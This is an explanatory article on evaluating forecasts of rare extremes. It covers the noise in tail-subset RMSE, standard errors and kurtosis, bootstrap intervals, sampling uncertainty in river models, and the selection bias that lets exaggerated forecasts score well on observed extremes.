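# Evaluating forecasts of rare extremes: the noise in tail-subset RMSE and how to compare models fairly

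## Defining the extremes and the comparison

Forecast verification checks forecasts against what later happened. Weather services, hydrologists and energy traders use it to choose between forecasting systems, mostly by comparing averages over every case in a test period. Many users care more about the extremes. A hospital planner wants to know which system does better on the hottest days, and a flood warden cares about the highest river levels. Evaluators therefore often select a tail subset, the few percent of cases with the highest or lowest observed values, and compute the average error on those cases alone. The usual measure is the root mean squared error (RMSE), called the tail-subset RMSE when computed on these cases.

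### Errors, averages and scores

A forecast predicts a future value, such as tomorrow's maximum temperature, and the observation is the value that occurs. The error is the forecast minus the observation, so a forecast of 31 °C for a day that reaches 34 °C has an error of −3 °C.

Take four days with errors of −3, +1, 0 and +2 °C. Their mean, the bias, is zero, because the misses cancel. Bias shows whether a forecaster runs systematically too warm or too cold, but it gives no idea of how large the individual misses are. The mean squared error (MSE) gets round the cancelling by squaring each error before averaging: (9 + 1 + 0 + 4) / 4 = 3.5. The RMSE is the square root of the MSE, here 1.87 °C, which brings the number back into degrees. For n cases with forecasts f and observations o:

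RMSE = √[ (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)² ]

Squaring gives large misses heavy weight. In the four-day example, the single 3 °C miss accounts for nine of the fourteen squared degrees.

An RMSE means little without a baseline, since a 2 °C error is poor where the weather is steady and good where it is changeable. A skill score is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to a baseline's score, so zero means no better than the baseline and one means perfect. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, use the overall distribution of observed values as the baseline, which contains no information about the particular day. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, study events that break historical records. They use a physics-based weather model as the baseline, because one made from past data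 would give such events a probability of zero.

All of these numbers also depend on the reference data, the dataset that the evaluator treats as the truth. For one town, this may be thermometer readings. For the whole globe, it is often ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that uses a weather model to fill the gaps between observations. ERA5 has errors, and many AI weather models were trained on it, which could bias a comparison in their favour. Biegert and colleagues therefore repeated part of their work with the operational analyses of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and got broadly the same results. But when Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined forecasts for 2020, changing only the reference data could reverse the ranking of the models. Anyone who reports a tail comparison should name the reference data and repeat the comparison on a second dataset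 if one exists.

A point forecast gives a single value, while a probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution. The distribution often comes from an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts for the same case. If 10 of 50 ensemble members put tomorrow's temperature above 35 °C, the forecast probability of exceeding 35 °C is 20 percent.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that two point forecasts may represent different things. Many AI weather models are trained to minimise squared error, so they end up estimating the mean of all the outcomes possible on the day. ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, HRES, is a single run of a physics-based model, so it describes one possible outcome. The mean is smoother and rarely reaches extreme values, while a single run sometimes does.

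### Why evaluators cut out the tail

The RMSE measures how large the errors are but not where in the range of values they fall. Rouse, Moss and colleagues demonstrate this in *Reflective error* with 500 artificial data points and a model that fits them well. They added large random errors to the 100 points closest to the mean in one run, and to the 100 points furthest from it in another. The RMSE was 0.48 in the first run and 0.49 in the second. A user who cares about extremes would find the second model far worse, although its overall RMSE is almost the same.

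There is a similar gap in weather forecasting. In *TailWeather*, Liu, Boy and Makkonen (2026) tested how well three leading forecast systems detected heatwaves. The systems' next-day temperature forecasts had an RMSE of about 1 °C, but their detection score, the number of correct detections divided by the sum of correct detections, misses and false alarms, was below 0.5 at best. This is a good reason to evaluate extremes separately.

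*Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part i* (2025) reports the 95 percent quantile of the absolute error, the value that 95 percent of the absolute errors do not exceed, as a kind of extremes metric. It reflects how large the worst errors are, but those errors may well fall on mild days. A tail subset instead contains the days with extreme weather, whether their forecasts were good or bad.

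### Setting the threshold

A tail subset needs a threshold, the value beyond which an observation counts as extreme. A case beyond the threshold is called an exceedance. Evaluators usually set the threshold at a quantile. For example, the cases above the 95 percent quantile (also called the 95th percentile) are the top 5 percent.

The choice of threshold is partly a matter of taste, and Rouse and colleagues remark that statistical thresholds can look somewhat arbitrary. Thresholds vary widely even for river flow alone. *HydroDiffusion* (2025) uses the top 0.1 percent of flows for one measure, the top 10 percent for another and the bottom 30 percent for low flows. A stricter threshold gets closer to the events people worry about but leaves fewer cases to average. Out of 1,000 days, the top 10 percent is 100 days, the top 5 percent is 50 and the top 1 percent is 10. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues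 (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, point out that evaluators often use the 95th percentile because their samples are small, and that it captures mostly moderate extremes. About 18 days a year exceed that threshold, and few people would call all of them extreme.

The evaluator must also choose between one overall threshold and a separate threshold for each place or season. Olivetti and Messori (2024), in *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?*, tried both on the same forecasts, which covered 2020 on a global grid with 702 forecasts per grid point. They first pooled all the data for the globe or a region and took the most extreme 5 percent, regardless of location. For heat, this tests forecasts of high temperatures, so the subset will consist largely of hot deserts and the tropics and may leave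 out a heatwave in Norway entirely. They then took the most extreme 5 percent at each grid point, about 35 cases, which tests forecasts of temperatures that are unusual for the place.

The threshold can also be fixed for the whole year or vary by month. With a single threshold for the year, every hot extreme outside the tropics falls in summer. Wessel and colleagues set a threshold for each grid cell, month and hour of the day, so an abnormally warm spell in January counts too. The single threshold is probably better for heat stroke warnings, while a grower worried about fruit trees blossoming too early would want the monthly one.

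Evaluators must also choose how to set the threshold. The simplest method is to rank the observations in the test period itself, as Ahmed and Güneyli (2025) do in *MMWSTM-ADRAN+* for temperatures in Baghdad and Olivetti and Messori do for 2020. This guarantees a fixed share of cases, but the threshold then depends on the test period. In a cool year, quite ordinary days make up the "extremes", and two studies that use the same 5 percent rule may cover different kinds of weather. Also, nobody can know the threshold until the period is over.

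Alternatively, the evaluator can fix the threshold beforehand from a long stretch of earlier data. Wessel and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both use 1979 to 2017. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at the highest or lowest value in that period for each grid cell and calendar month. A fixed threshold is the same for every later test, and a forecaster can state in advance the probability that a value will pass it, but the evaluator no longer controls the number of exceedances. For 2020, Zhang and colleagues counted 162,751 heat records and 32,991 cold records, an imbalance expected in a warming climate.

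Extra conditions also change the number of cases. Liu and colleagues define a heatwave as at least three consecutive days above the local 90th percentile of daily maximum temperature. Roughly 10 percent of days exceed that percentile, but only 4.6 percent of land cell-days in their reference period belong to a heatwave. A report on extremes should give both the definition and the number of cases.

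### A worked example with 1,000 days

Suppose two models, A and B, each issue a point forecast of the next day's maximum temperature in one town for 1,000 consecutive days. A thermometer in the town supplies the reference data. The 50 days with the highest observed maxima form the upper tail subset, and the 50 with the lowest form the lower one. The thresholds come from the test period and do not vary by season, which is the simplest set-up and a common one. Since 1,000 days is a little under three years, the 50 hottest days come from two or three summers, and many of them will be consecutive days in the same heatwave.

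Now suppose that both models have an RMSE of 1.8 °C over all 1,000 days, and that on the 50 hottest days A has an RMSE of 2.0 °C and B has 2.3 °C. These numbers are invented but realistic in size. Anyone who runs or reads such a comparison needs to know whether the evidence is strong enough to conclude that the models are equally good in general and that A is better in the heat.

### Where tail-subset errors appear

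In the Baghdad study, Ahmed and Güneyli compared their own neural network with three others on next-day maximum temperature. Their test set is the last fifth of a 2,192-day record, so each 5 percent tail holds about 20 days. The test set begins in late 2023 and contains only one summer. On the hottest days, a rival network, N-BEATS, had an RMSE of 1.30 °C against 1.37 °C for theirs. On the coldest days, N-BEATS had 2.93 °C against 1.52 °C. A gap of 0.07 °C over some 20 days from a single summer is too small to rank the two networks, though the cold-day gap is harder to attribute to chance. Ahmed and Güneyli note that the tail values vary more than the overall RMSE. The study's "observations" are a blend of three weather centres' model output, not thermometer readings, which is another reason to ask about reference data.

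Hydrologists report high-flow and low-flow errors in much the same way. *Update hydrological states or meteorological forcings?* (Jamaat, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested river models on 531 basins in the United States and reported separate RMSEs for the top 2 percent and the bottom 30 percent of flows. The top 2 percent is about 73 days per basin over the ten-year test period. The median high-flow RMSE was 3.36 mm per day for a model with physical equations built in and 3.54 for a purely statistical neural network. Correcting both models with recent river measurements lowered these errors to 2.66 and 2.63, putting the neural network ahead by 0.03.

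Gani, He and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Time-Series Models Meet Volatility*, scored nine models on Australian wholesale electricity prices, where half-hourly prices can reach thousands of dollars per megawatt-hour. For forecasts one day ahead, the RMSE was between 431 and 453 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour over all cases, and between 1,368 and 1,410 on the highest and lowest 5 percent of prices together. An RMSE about three times as large means squared errors about ten times as large, and these cases are one tenth of the data. By this rough calculation, nearly all of the squared error comes from the tails, so the overall RMSE is already in effect a score for price spikes. For temperature in Baghdad, by contrast, the new network's RMSE was slightly lower on the hottest days than on all days.

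The early debate over AI weather models also relied on tail-subset RMSE. Olivetti and Messori compared HRES with two AI models, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, on the most extreme 5 percent of cases in 2020. With thresholds pooled over the globe, GraphCast beat HRES on hot, cold and windy extremes at most lead times (how far ahead the forecast looks). Pangu-Weather beat HRES only on heat one to three days ahead, and did worse than HRES on heat and wind at longer lead times. HRES beat both AI models on hot extremes in North America and East Asia. These AI models belong to an earlier generation that issued only point forecasts. Newer ones issue ensembles, and the debate has moved to record-breaking events, on which studies published in 2026 disagree.

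These comparisons have two separate faults, noise and selection bias. In the example, B's squared errors on the 50 hottest days total 64.5 squared degrees more than A's, which is about what a single 8 °C miss would contribute. One bad forecast could therefore account for the whole difference. A longer test period or more locations would reduce this noise. Selection bias arises because the evaluator chose those 50 days after they turned out hot. A forecaster who habitually guesses high does well on them, and the days when that habit increases the error are not scored. Van Velthoven and colleagues show that even an ideal forecast of the mean will be too low on a subset chosen this way. More data does not remove this bias, and neither does fixing the threshold in advance if the evaluator still discards the days below it. The solution is to keep every day in the comparison and use a score that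 emphasizes the extremes.

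## Measuring how noisy a tail RMSE is

An evaluator can estimate the noise in a tail RMSE by computing its standard error from the forecast errors. The standard error describes how much the RMSE would typically vary if the same model were tested on many periods of the same length. With 50 tail cases, it is often as large as the gap between the two models being compared.

The calculation below is for one forecaster and assumes independent cases. Days in the same heatwave are not independent, so with real data the noise is usually larger than the formula gives.

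### The standard error, step by step

The MSE is an average, and the standard error of any average of independent values is the standard deviation of those values divided by the square root of their number. If s is the standard deviation of the squared errors and n is the number of cases, then:

SE(MSE) = s / √n

The RMSE is the square root of the MSE, and a small change in a number changes its square root by that change divided by twice the root. For example, if the MSE goes from 9.0 to 9.6, the RMSE goes from 3.0 to about 3.1, and 0.6 / (2 × 3.0) is 0.1. So:

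SE(RMSE) ≈ SE(MSE) / (2 × RMSE)

The four-day example from earlier has an RMSE of 1.87 °C, and its squared errors of 9, 1, 0 and 4 have a standard deviation of 4.04. The standard error of the MSE is 4.04 / √4 = 2.02, and the standard error of the RMSE is 2.02 / (2 × 1.87) = 0.54 °C. Four days are far too few to trust the result, but the steps are the same for 50 or 5,000 days.

A second version of the formula makes it clearer what the noise depends on. Suppose the errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The variance of the squared errors is then the mean fourth power of the errors minus σ⁴. The kurtosis, K, is the mean fourth power divided by σ⁴, so this variance equals (K − 1)σ⁴. Putting it into the two steps above gives:

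SE(RMSE) ≈ RMSE × √((K − 1) / (4n))

The noise, as a share of the RMSE, depends only on the number of cases and the kurtosis.

Errors on the hottest days rarely average zero, but the formula still holds if the evaluator computes K from the raw errors, as their mean fourth power divided by the square of the MSE. Most statistical software subtracts the mean error first, and some packages also subtract 3 from the result, so it is safer to compute K directly or use the first version of the formula.

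### What kurtosis measures

Kurtosis measures how much of the spread in the errors comes from a few large ones. Its lowest possible value is 1, when every error has the same size. It is 1.8 when all errors between two limits are equally likely and 3 when the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). Higher values mean that most errors are small and a few are very large. For example, the kurtosis is about 10 if the errors are normally distributed but the distribution is 3.5 times as wide on one day in 20. A temperature model that is usually close but sometimes mistimes the arrival of a cold front could have errors like this.

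The standard error as a percentage of the RMSE is then:

| Number of cases | Kurtosis 3 (normal) | Kurtosis 6 | Kurtosis 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 11.2 | 15.0 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 15.8 | 21.2 |
| 20 | 15.8 | 25.0 | 33.5 |

In the 1,000-day example, normal errors would give the overall RMSE of 1.8 °C a standard error of 0.04 °C. On the 50 hottest days, the standard error is 0.20 °C for model A's RMSE of 2.0 °C and 0.23 °C for model B's RMSE of 2.3 °C. The standard error of the 0.3 °C gap between them needs a separate calculation, because both models forecast the same 50 days and probably made large errors on many of the same ones.

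For the Baghdad comparison, with about 20 days and normal errors, the formula gives a standard error of 0.22 °C for an RMSE of 1.37 °C. This is about three times the 0.07 °C gap between the two networks on the hottest days.

### An interval for a tail RMSE of 3.0 °C

Suppose a model has an RMSE of 3.0 °C on 50 tail days. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of that value. If the evaluator repeated the test over many periods, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the RMSE that an infinitely long test would give.

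With normal errors, the standard error is 0.30 °C and the interval runs from 2.4 to 3.6 °C. With a kurtosis of 10, the standard error is 0.64 °C and the interval runs from 1.75 to 4.25 °C, so the data are compatible both with a model that forecasts heat well and with one whose RMSE is more than twice as large.

These intervals are symmetric, but the uncertainty is not quite symmetric, because an RMSE cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit. For normal errors, the exact interval based on the chi-squared distribution is 2.5 to 3.7 °C here, so the symmetric approximation is good. The approximation is rougher for a kurtosis of 10, where computing the interval on the logarithm of the RMSE gives 2.0 to 4.5 °C instead. These two reasonable methods differ by about a quarter of a degree at each end, so there is no point in reporting the limits to two decimal places.

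### Where the noise comes from

In these examples, the standard error rises about sixteenfold, from 0.04 °C for all 1,000 days to 0.64 °C for the 50 tail days with a kurtosis of 10. The largest cause is the drop from 1,000 cases to 50, which multiplies the standard error by 4.5, the square root of 20. Raising the kurtosis from 3 to 10 multiplies it by another 2.1, and the higher RMSE, 3.0 °C instead of 1.8 °C, accounts for the remaining factor of 1.7.

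Errors are often larger in the tail even when the forecasting system is no worse at its job there. Sterk and Holland (2018), in *Extreme value laws and mean squared error growth in dynamical systems*, studied this with pairs of forecasts from the same model that start from slightly different conditions. They treated one forecast in each pair as the observation, X, and kept only the pairs in which it exceeded a threshold, u. If the two forecasts follow a linear relationship with correlation ρ, and X has mean μ, the MSE on the exceedances has three parts:

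MSE(u) = (1 − ρ²) Var(X) + (1 − ρ)² Var(X | X > u) + (1 − ρ)² (E(X | X > u) − μ)²

The first part does not depend on the threshold. The second depends on how much the exceedances vary. The last grows as the threshold rises, because the exceedances lie further from the mean and the forecast covers only part of that distance. If X is normal, the RMSE on the top 5 percent of cases is 8 percent higher than on all cases when the correlation is 0.9, and 23 percent higher when it is 0.7.

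Sterk and Holland showed that the MSE always increases with the threshold once the threshold is high enough, but for quantities with an upper limit it can first fall over a range of moderate thresholds. They illustrated this with two simple mathematical maps and two small models of the atmosphere and El Niño, which are much simpler than real weather. Their formula also assumes that the random part of the error has the same spread everywhere. This is not true for river flow, at least, where errors become more variable as the flow increases.

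Squaring the errors adds to the noise. Even if the errors are normally distributed, the largest 5 percent in magnitude contribute 28 percent of the MSE. Suppose a tail subset has 50 days, with an error of 1 °C on 49 of them and 6 °C on the other. That one day contributes 36 of the 85 °C² in the sum of squared errors, or 42 percent, and raises the RMSE from 1.0 to 1.3 °C. If there were 1,000 days and the other errors were still 1 °C, the same 6 °C error would contribute 3.5 percent of the sum and raise the RMSE by less than 2 percent.

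These 50 errors have a kurtosis of 9.3, so a kurtosis of 10 is not unusual in a sample of this size, where one bad day is enough to produce it. If the errors were normal, an error of six standard deviations would occur about once in 500 million cases.

The threshold is uncertain too. If an evaluator takes the 50 hottest of 1,000 days, the threshold is an estimate of the level that 5 percent of days exceed in the long run. Even if the days were independent, the number exceeding the true level would vary between periods with a standard deviation of about 7, so 36 to 64 days would be unremarkable. This uncertainty matters most when a large error falls near the threshold. If the day with the 6 °C error were the fiftieth hottest, a thermometer reading a tenth of a degree lower could remove it from the subset and reduce the RMSE from 1.3 to 1.0 °C.

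A bootstrap can include the noise from the threshold. The evaluator draws 1,000 days at random, with replacement, from the original 1,000, computes the RMSE on the 50 hottest days in the new sample, and repeats this many times. The spread of these RMSEs reflects variation in both the threshold and the errors. Resampling only the original 50 hottest days would hold the threshold fixed and miss part of the noise.

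This is slow for large datasets, but Breivik and Aarnes (2017), in *Efficient bootstrap estimates for tail statistics*, showed that resampling only the highest values is enough. They calculated that if a statistic uses more than about ten values, keeping three times as many is sufficient, so the 150 hottest days would do here. Strictly, the number of draws from these values should vary between resamples, as it would in a full bootstrap, but they found that this made very little difference. In their tests on North Sea wave heights, 1,000 resamples gave stable intervals, while the 200 that a standard textbook recommends was slightly too few. They also point out that bootstrap intervals of this type tend to be too narrow. One reason is that a resample can never contain an error larger than the largest one observed.

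### Evidence from river forecasting

Hydrologists have examined the influence of single cases closely, because many rivers run low for most of the year and very high on a few days. Newman, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Development of a large-sample watershed-scale hydrometeorological dataset for the contiguous USA*, ran a standard model of snow and soil moisture on 671 US river basins with little human disturbance. For each basin they adjusted 20 of the model's parameters to minimise the RMSE of daily flow over about 5,500 days. They then sorted the days by squared error and added up how much the worst ones contributed. Here are their results for the median basin, next to what normal errors would give:

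| Days with the largest errors | Share of squared error, median basin (%) | Share if errors were normal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 33 | 2 |
| 100 | 70 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 62 |

A basin with exactly these shares would have a kurtosis of at least 80. By the formula above, its RMSE over all 5,500 days in the record, before selecting a tail, would be about as noisy as one computed from 130 normal errors.

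In 15 of the 671 basins, a single day accounted for at least half of the total squared error. Newman and colleagues treat these as potential outliers. They suggest using the list of worst days to decide where to check the rainfall data and flow records, since a huge error may come from faulty data rather than the model. Error was most concentrated in a few days in dry regions, such as the desert Southwest and the high plains, where a few storms produce most of the high flows. It was less concentrated in basins with a lot of snow.

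*How many models do we need to simulate hydrologic processes* (Knoben, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2008 study by Clark and colleagues in which 10 of about 4,000 time steps produced about 70 percent of the model error in one basin. It also cites a 2021 paper by Clark and colleagues on sampling uncertainty, the hydrologists' term for how much a score depends on the particular days in the test. That paper used the 671 basins and two common scores, each with a maximum of 1. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency is a skill score with the mean flow as its baseline, and the Kling–Gupta efficiency combines the correlation between simulated and observed flow with the ratios of their means and standard deviations. In most basins the uncertainty interval was wider than 0.10, far larger than many of the score differences that hydrologists treat as meaningful.

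Knoben and colleagues then tested how this affects the choice of a model. They compared 36 models in 559 basins over a ten-year validation period, but excluded four basins from the uncertainty analysis because those basins had years without any flow. In each remaining basin, they took the model with the highest Kling–Gupta score and resampled whole years 1,000 times to get the interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile of its score. They counted any model whose score fell inside this interval as equivalent to the best one.

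Almost every model had the highest score in at least one basin. With sampling uncertainty taken into account, one model was equivalent to the best in 362 basins, although it had the highest score in only slightly more than 70. Four models were enough to cover 95 percent of the basins, and ten covered all of them.

The amount of noise varied a lot between rivers. The Satsop River in Washington has a regular seasonal pattern, and only a handful of models matched the best one. Millers Creek in Texas has irregular bursts of high flow, and all 36 models fell within the interval. When Knoben and colleagues repeated the analysis with a score that emphasises low flows, fewer models were equivalent and they needed eight models to cover 95 percent of the basins. So part of the difficulty comes from the weight that the usual scores give to high flows.

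Knoben and colleagues' method probably overstates how hard it is to tell models apart, because it uses the uncertainty of the best model's score and ignores that all the models were tested on the same storms. A direct test of the difference between two models could separate some pairs that these intervals cannot. Knoben and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not compute intervals for the other models, and that a model may count as equivalent only because its score happened to fall just inside the limit.

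A later study found much less ambiguity. Gründemann, Knoben and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large-domain model performance under sampling uncertainty*, compared the US National Water Model with 17 simple benchmarks, such as the average flow for the calendar day, in about 4,900 basins. They computed intervals for both the model and the benchmarks, again by resampling years, and compared the model with the best benchmark in each basin. The two intervals did not overlap in 60 to 75 percent of basins, depending on the group of basins and on whether the model or the benchmark performed better.

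The contrast probably has two causes. The evaluation period covered up to 37 years, and a full river model and a simple rule can differ by a lot, while many of Knoben and colleagues' 36 models performed similarly. Noise makes close comparisons hard to decide, but larger differences can still be detectable.

These studies show that a few days dominate the error, but not that those days are extremes. Rouse and colleagues designed the reflective error to measure how much of the error falls on unusual values. It weights each squared error by how unusual the observed value is, takes the root mean square and divides it by the ordinary RMSE. The result is near 1 when nearly all of the error falls on unusual values and near 0 when it falls on common ones. In their two artificial examples with almost the same RMSE, the reflective error was 0.31 when the extra errors were close to the mean and 0.80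 when they were far from it.

A neural network that simulated the flow of two English rivers had a reflective error of 0.92 on the Avon and 0.95 on the Exe, so most of its squared error fell on unusual flows. But the weights come from a fitted probability curve, and for skewed data such as river flow they are already close to 1 for flows that are well above normal but are not floods.

### When the formula fails

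The formula requires the errors to have a finite fourth moment, meaning that their mean fourth power approaches a fixed number as the sample grows. If very large errors are common enough, it never does, and both the kurtosis and the standard error of the MSE are infinite. For example, Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve with thicker tails, has a finite standard deviation but infinite kurtosis.

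Statisticians describe the thickness of a tail with the tail index, ξ. A negative index means the quantity has an upper limit. Zero means the tail thins out quickly, as in the normal distribution, and a larger positive index means very large values are more common. According to Sterk and Holland, the generalised Pareto distribution, the standard model of exceedances, has a finite mean and variance if its tail index is below 1/2. Squaring the errors doubles their tail index, so the squared errors have a finite variance, and the formula works, only if the errors' own tail index is below 1/4.

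When the tail index is between 1/4 and 1/2, the true RMSE exists but the estimate approaches it slowly. Halving the noise normally takes four times as many cases, but with a tail index of 0.4 it takes 32 times as many.

Every physical quantity has a limit. Sterk and Holland expect a negative tail index for quantities such as wind speed in the systems they study, and temperature errors are unlikely to cause much trouble. Errors in rainfall, river flow and electricity prices are more likely to, because the limits of these quantities are so far away that, in a sample of realistic size, the errors may behave as though they had no limit.

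The failure is hard to spot from the standard error alone. The kurtosis computed from the raw errors of n cases cannot exceed n, and it reaches n only if a single case supplies the whole MSE. Even then, the computed standard error of the RMSE is exactly half the RMSE. So a standard error of 20 or 30 percent of the RMSE may look tolerable when the true uncertainty is much larger.

It is better to check the errors directly, for example by reporting the share of the MSE that comes from the largest error and recomputing the RMSE without that case. If the RMSE changes by more than the gap between the models, the ranking depends on that one case. It also helps to plot the RMSE as cases accumulate. If it drifts down slowly and jumps up at each large error, doubling the data will probably not stabilize it.

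### Absolute and trimmed errors

The mean absolute error (MAE) is less influenced by large errors than RMSE because it averages the absolute errors without squaring them. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the absolute errors divided by the square root of n. This formula requires only that the errors have a tail index below 1/2.

In the example with 49 errors of 1 °C and one of 6 °C, the MAE is 1.10 °C with a standard error of 0.10 °C. The RMSE is 1.30 °C with a standard error of 0.27 °C. The 6 °C error accounts for 11 percent of the total absolute error but 42 percent of the total squared error.

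The gain from using the MAE instead of the RMSE depends on the kurtosis of the errors. With 50 normal errors, the standard error of the MAE is 10.7 percent of its value, slightly worse than the 10 percent for the RMSE. If the standard deviation of the errors is 3.5 times as large on one day in 20, the standard error with 50 errors is 14 percent for the MAE and 22 percent for the RMSE.

Under the MAE, one miss of 6 °C counts the same as six misses of 1 °C, but for a hospital or a flood warden the single large miss may do far more harm. The best forecast under the MAE is also the median of the possible outcomes, not the mean as under RMSE. For rainfall or river flow, where a few outcomes are much larger than the rest, the median is usually lower than the mean. Switching from RMSE to MAE can therefore change the ranking for reasons unrelated to noise.

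A trimmed score discards the largest errors before averaging. Removing the worst 2 percent of the 50 cases removes the single 6 °C error and lowers the RMSE from 1.30 to 1.00 °C. The trimmed score is much more stable, but it hides the failure that a user of the forecast would most want to know about. Trimming also makes it harder to compare two models, because the worst day for one may not be the worst day for the other, so each model is scored on a slightly different set of days. And the evaluator has to choose how much to trim, and could pick the amount that gives the preferred answer.

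Trimming makes sense when an error comes from faulty reference data, such as a broken river gauge, but the evaluator should then remove that case for every model and state the reason. For real forecast errors, it is better to keep the untrimmed RMSE and report it with its standard error and the MAE on the same cases. If RMSE and MAE rank the models differently, the evaluator should look at the few days that cause the disagreement before naming a winner.

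## Checking for the bias that comes from selecting observed extremes

Selection bias makes even calibrated forecasts look too low on the hottest days and too high on the coldest ones, however long the test period is. An evaluator can estimate the size of this bias and check whether it explains the gap between two models.

### Why an ideal forecast is too low on hot days

Suppose that, given all the information available today, tomorrow's maximum temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 33 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The forecast that minimizes expected squared error is the mean, 33 °C. Over many days like this one, the errors average zero because the hotter days balance the cooler ones.

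Suppose an evaluator keeps only the days that pass 34 °C. About 31 percent of these days do, and their average maximum is 35.3 °C. The forecast was 33 °C on all of them, so it is 2.3 °C too low on average. The forecaster made no mistake; the bias appears because the evaluator dropped the cooler days that would have balanced the hotter ones.

The general argument is short. Let μ be the forecast, u the threshold and p the probability that the observation exceeds u. Let U be the average of the outcomes above the threshold and L the average of the outcomes at or below it. Since μ is the mean of all the outcomes:

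μ = pU + (1 − p)L

Subtracting this from U gives the average shortfall on the selected days:

U − μ = (1 − p)(U − L)

U is always greater than L, so the shortfall is positive whenever the observation could fall on either side of the threshold. This is true even if the threshold is no higher than the forecast. In the example, a threshold of 32 °C selects 69 percent of days, and the forecast is still 1.0 °C too low on average on those days.

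Van Velthoven and colleagues make the same argument and add that the shortfall cannot shrink as the threshold rises. A higher threshold removes the lowest of the selected outcomes, so the average of the rest is the same or higher, while the forecast does not change. With a threshold of 36 °C, 7 percent of the days qualify, their average is 36.9 °C, and the shortfall is 3.9 °C.

The argument requires finite averages, a threshold known in advance, and the same reference data for selecting the days and measuring the errors. If the evaluator selects extreme days with ERA5 but measures errors against thermometers, the argument no longer establishes whether the average error is positive or negative.

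This result also applies to one forecast situation at a time. A tail subset pools many situations, some with a forecast of 33 °C and others with 38 °C. Each contributes a shortfall or none, so the pooled forecasts are still too low on average, but the pooled shortfall may not grow steadily because the mix of situations changes as the threshold rises. Even so, if a model under-predicts more as events become more extreme, that does not prove it cannot predict extremes. Van Velthoven and colleagues raise this point in the dispute over AI models and record-breaking weather.

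### Three forecasters in a simulation

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, tested how selecting observed extremes affects the ranking of forecasters when the best one is known in advance. They simulated 10,000 observations with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, each the sum of a predictable part with a variance of 1/3 and noise with a variance of 2/3.

The comparison used three forecasters. The perfect forecaster forecasts exactly the predictable part of each observation. The unconditional forecaster always forecasts 0, the long-run average. The extremist always adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast, which is two and a half standard deviations of the observations. The tail subset contains the observations above 1.64, which are the top 5 percent.

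| Forecaster | MSE, all cases | MSE, top 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Over all cases, the extremist is about ten times worse than the perfect forecaster, but it scores better on the top 5 percent. Using the MAE instead of the MSE does not help, because the tail MAE is 1.35 for the perfect forecaster and 1.16 for the extremist.

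The sample was too large for chance to explain this. Everything in the simulation follows a normal distribution, so we can calculate the MSE each forecaster would have in an infinitely long test. When the observation is y, the perfect forecast averages y/3, with a variance of 2/9. The top 5 percent of observations average 2.06, so the perfect forecasts for them average 0.69, which is about 1.375 too low on average. The expected tail MSE is 2.17, of which 1.89 (the square of 1.375) comes from this shortfall.

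A forecaster can remove the shortfall by adding 1.375 to every perfect forecast. This cuts the expected tail MSE from about 2.17 to 0.28 but raises the overall MSE almost fourfold, from 0.67 to about 2.56. The tail score improves even though the new forecasts contain no more information than the old ones.

The shortfall also rises with the threshold, from 1.17 for the top 10 percent of observations to 1.78 for the top 1 percent, so exaggerating improves the score most in the subsets closest to real disasters.

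Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. If people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, the best strategy is to predict one every time, and skilful forecasters look bad. Lerch and colleagues point out that the public usually judges forecasts this way. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn people before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309. The scientists were acquitted three years later.

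Larger errors in the tails need not mean worse forecasting, though they are commonly interpreted that way. As Sterk and Holland's formula showed, even a perfect forecaster can have larger errors there. The perfect forecaster in the simulation has an expected RMSE of 0.82 over all cases and 1.47 on the top 5 percent. The same caution applies to real forecasts. *A Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Based Ocean State Forecasts* (2026) compares the RMSE on the highest and lowest 10 percent of sea surface temperatures and sea levels with the RMSE on all cases. It finds generally higher errors in the tails and concludes that the overall RMSE can mask them.

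### Why weighting by the outcome spoils a score

Scoring only the extremes ranks forecasters the same way as scoring every case with a weight of 1 for extremes and 0 for the rest. The zeros change the average, but by the same factor for every forecaster. A theorem about weighted scores therefore applies.

A scoring rule for probabilistic forecasts is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe in. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, looked for ways to emphasise the tails while keeping the score proper. According to Lerch and colleagues, Gneiting and Ranjan showed that multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper.

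The reason is simple. Let g(y) be the density of the forecaster's true belief and w(y) the weight. The expected weighted score averages the ordinary score over outcomes, and each outcome counts in proportion to w(y)g(y). This is the same, up to a constant factor, as the expected ordinary score in a world where the outcomes have this density:

f(y) = w(y)g(y) / ∫ w(z)g(z) dz

Because the ordinary score is proper, the best forecast is f, the distribution that outcomes would follow in that hypothetical case, rather than g.

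With a hard threshold, f is the forecaster's belief with the part below the threshold removed and the rest rescaled to total 100 percent. In the temperature example, an honest forecaster gives a 7 percent chance of passing 36 °C, but the forecaster who scores best on the subset above 36 °C gives a 100 percent chance. Under squared error, the best-scoring point forecast on that subset is 36.9 °C, the mean of the rescaled distribution, although the honest forecast is 33 °C.

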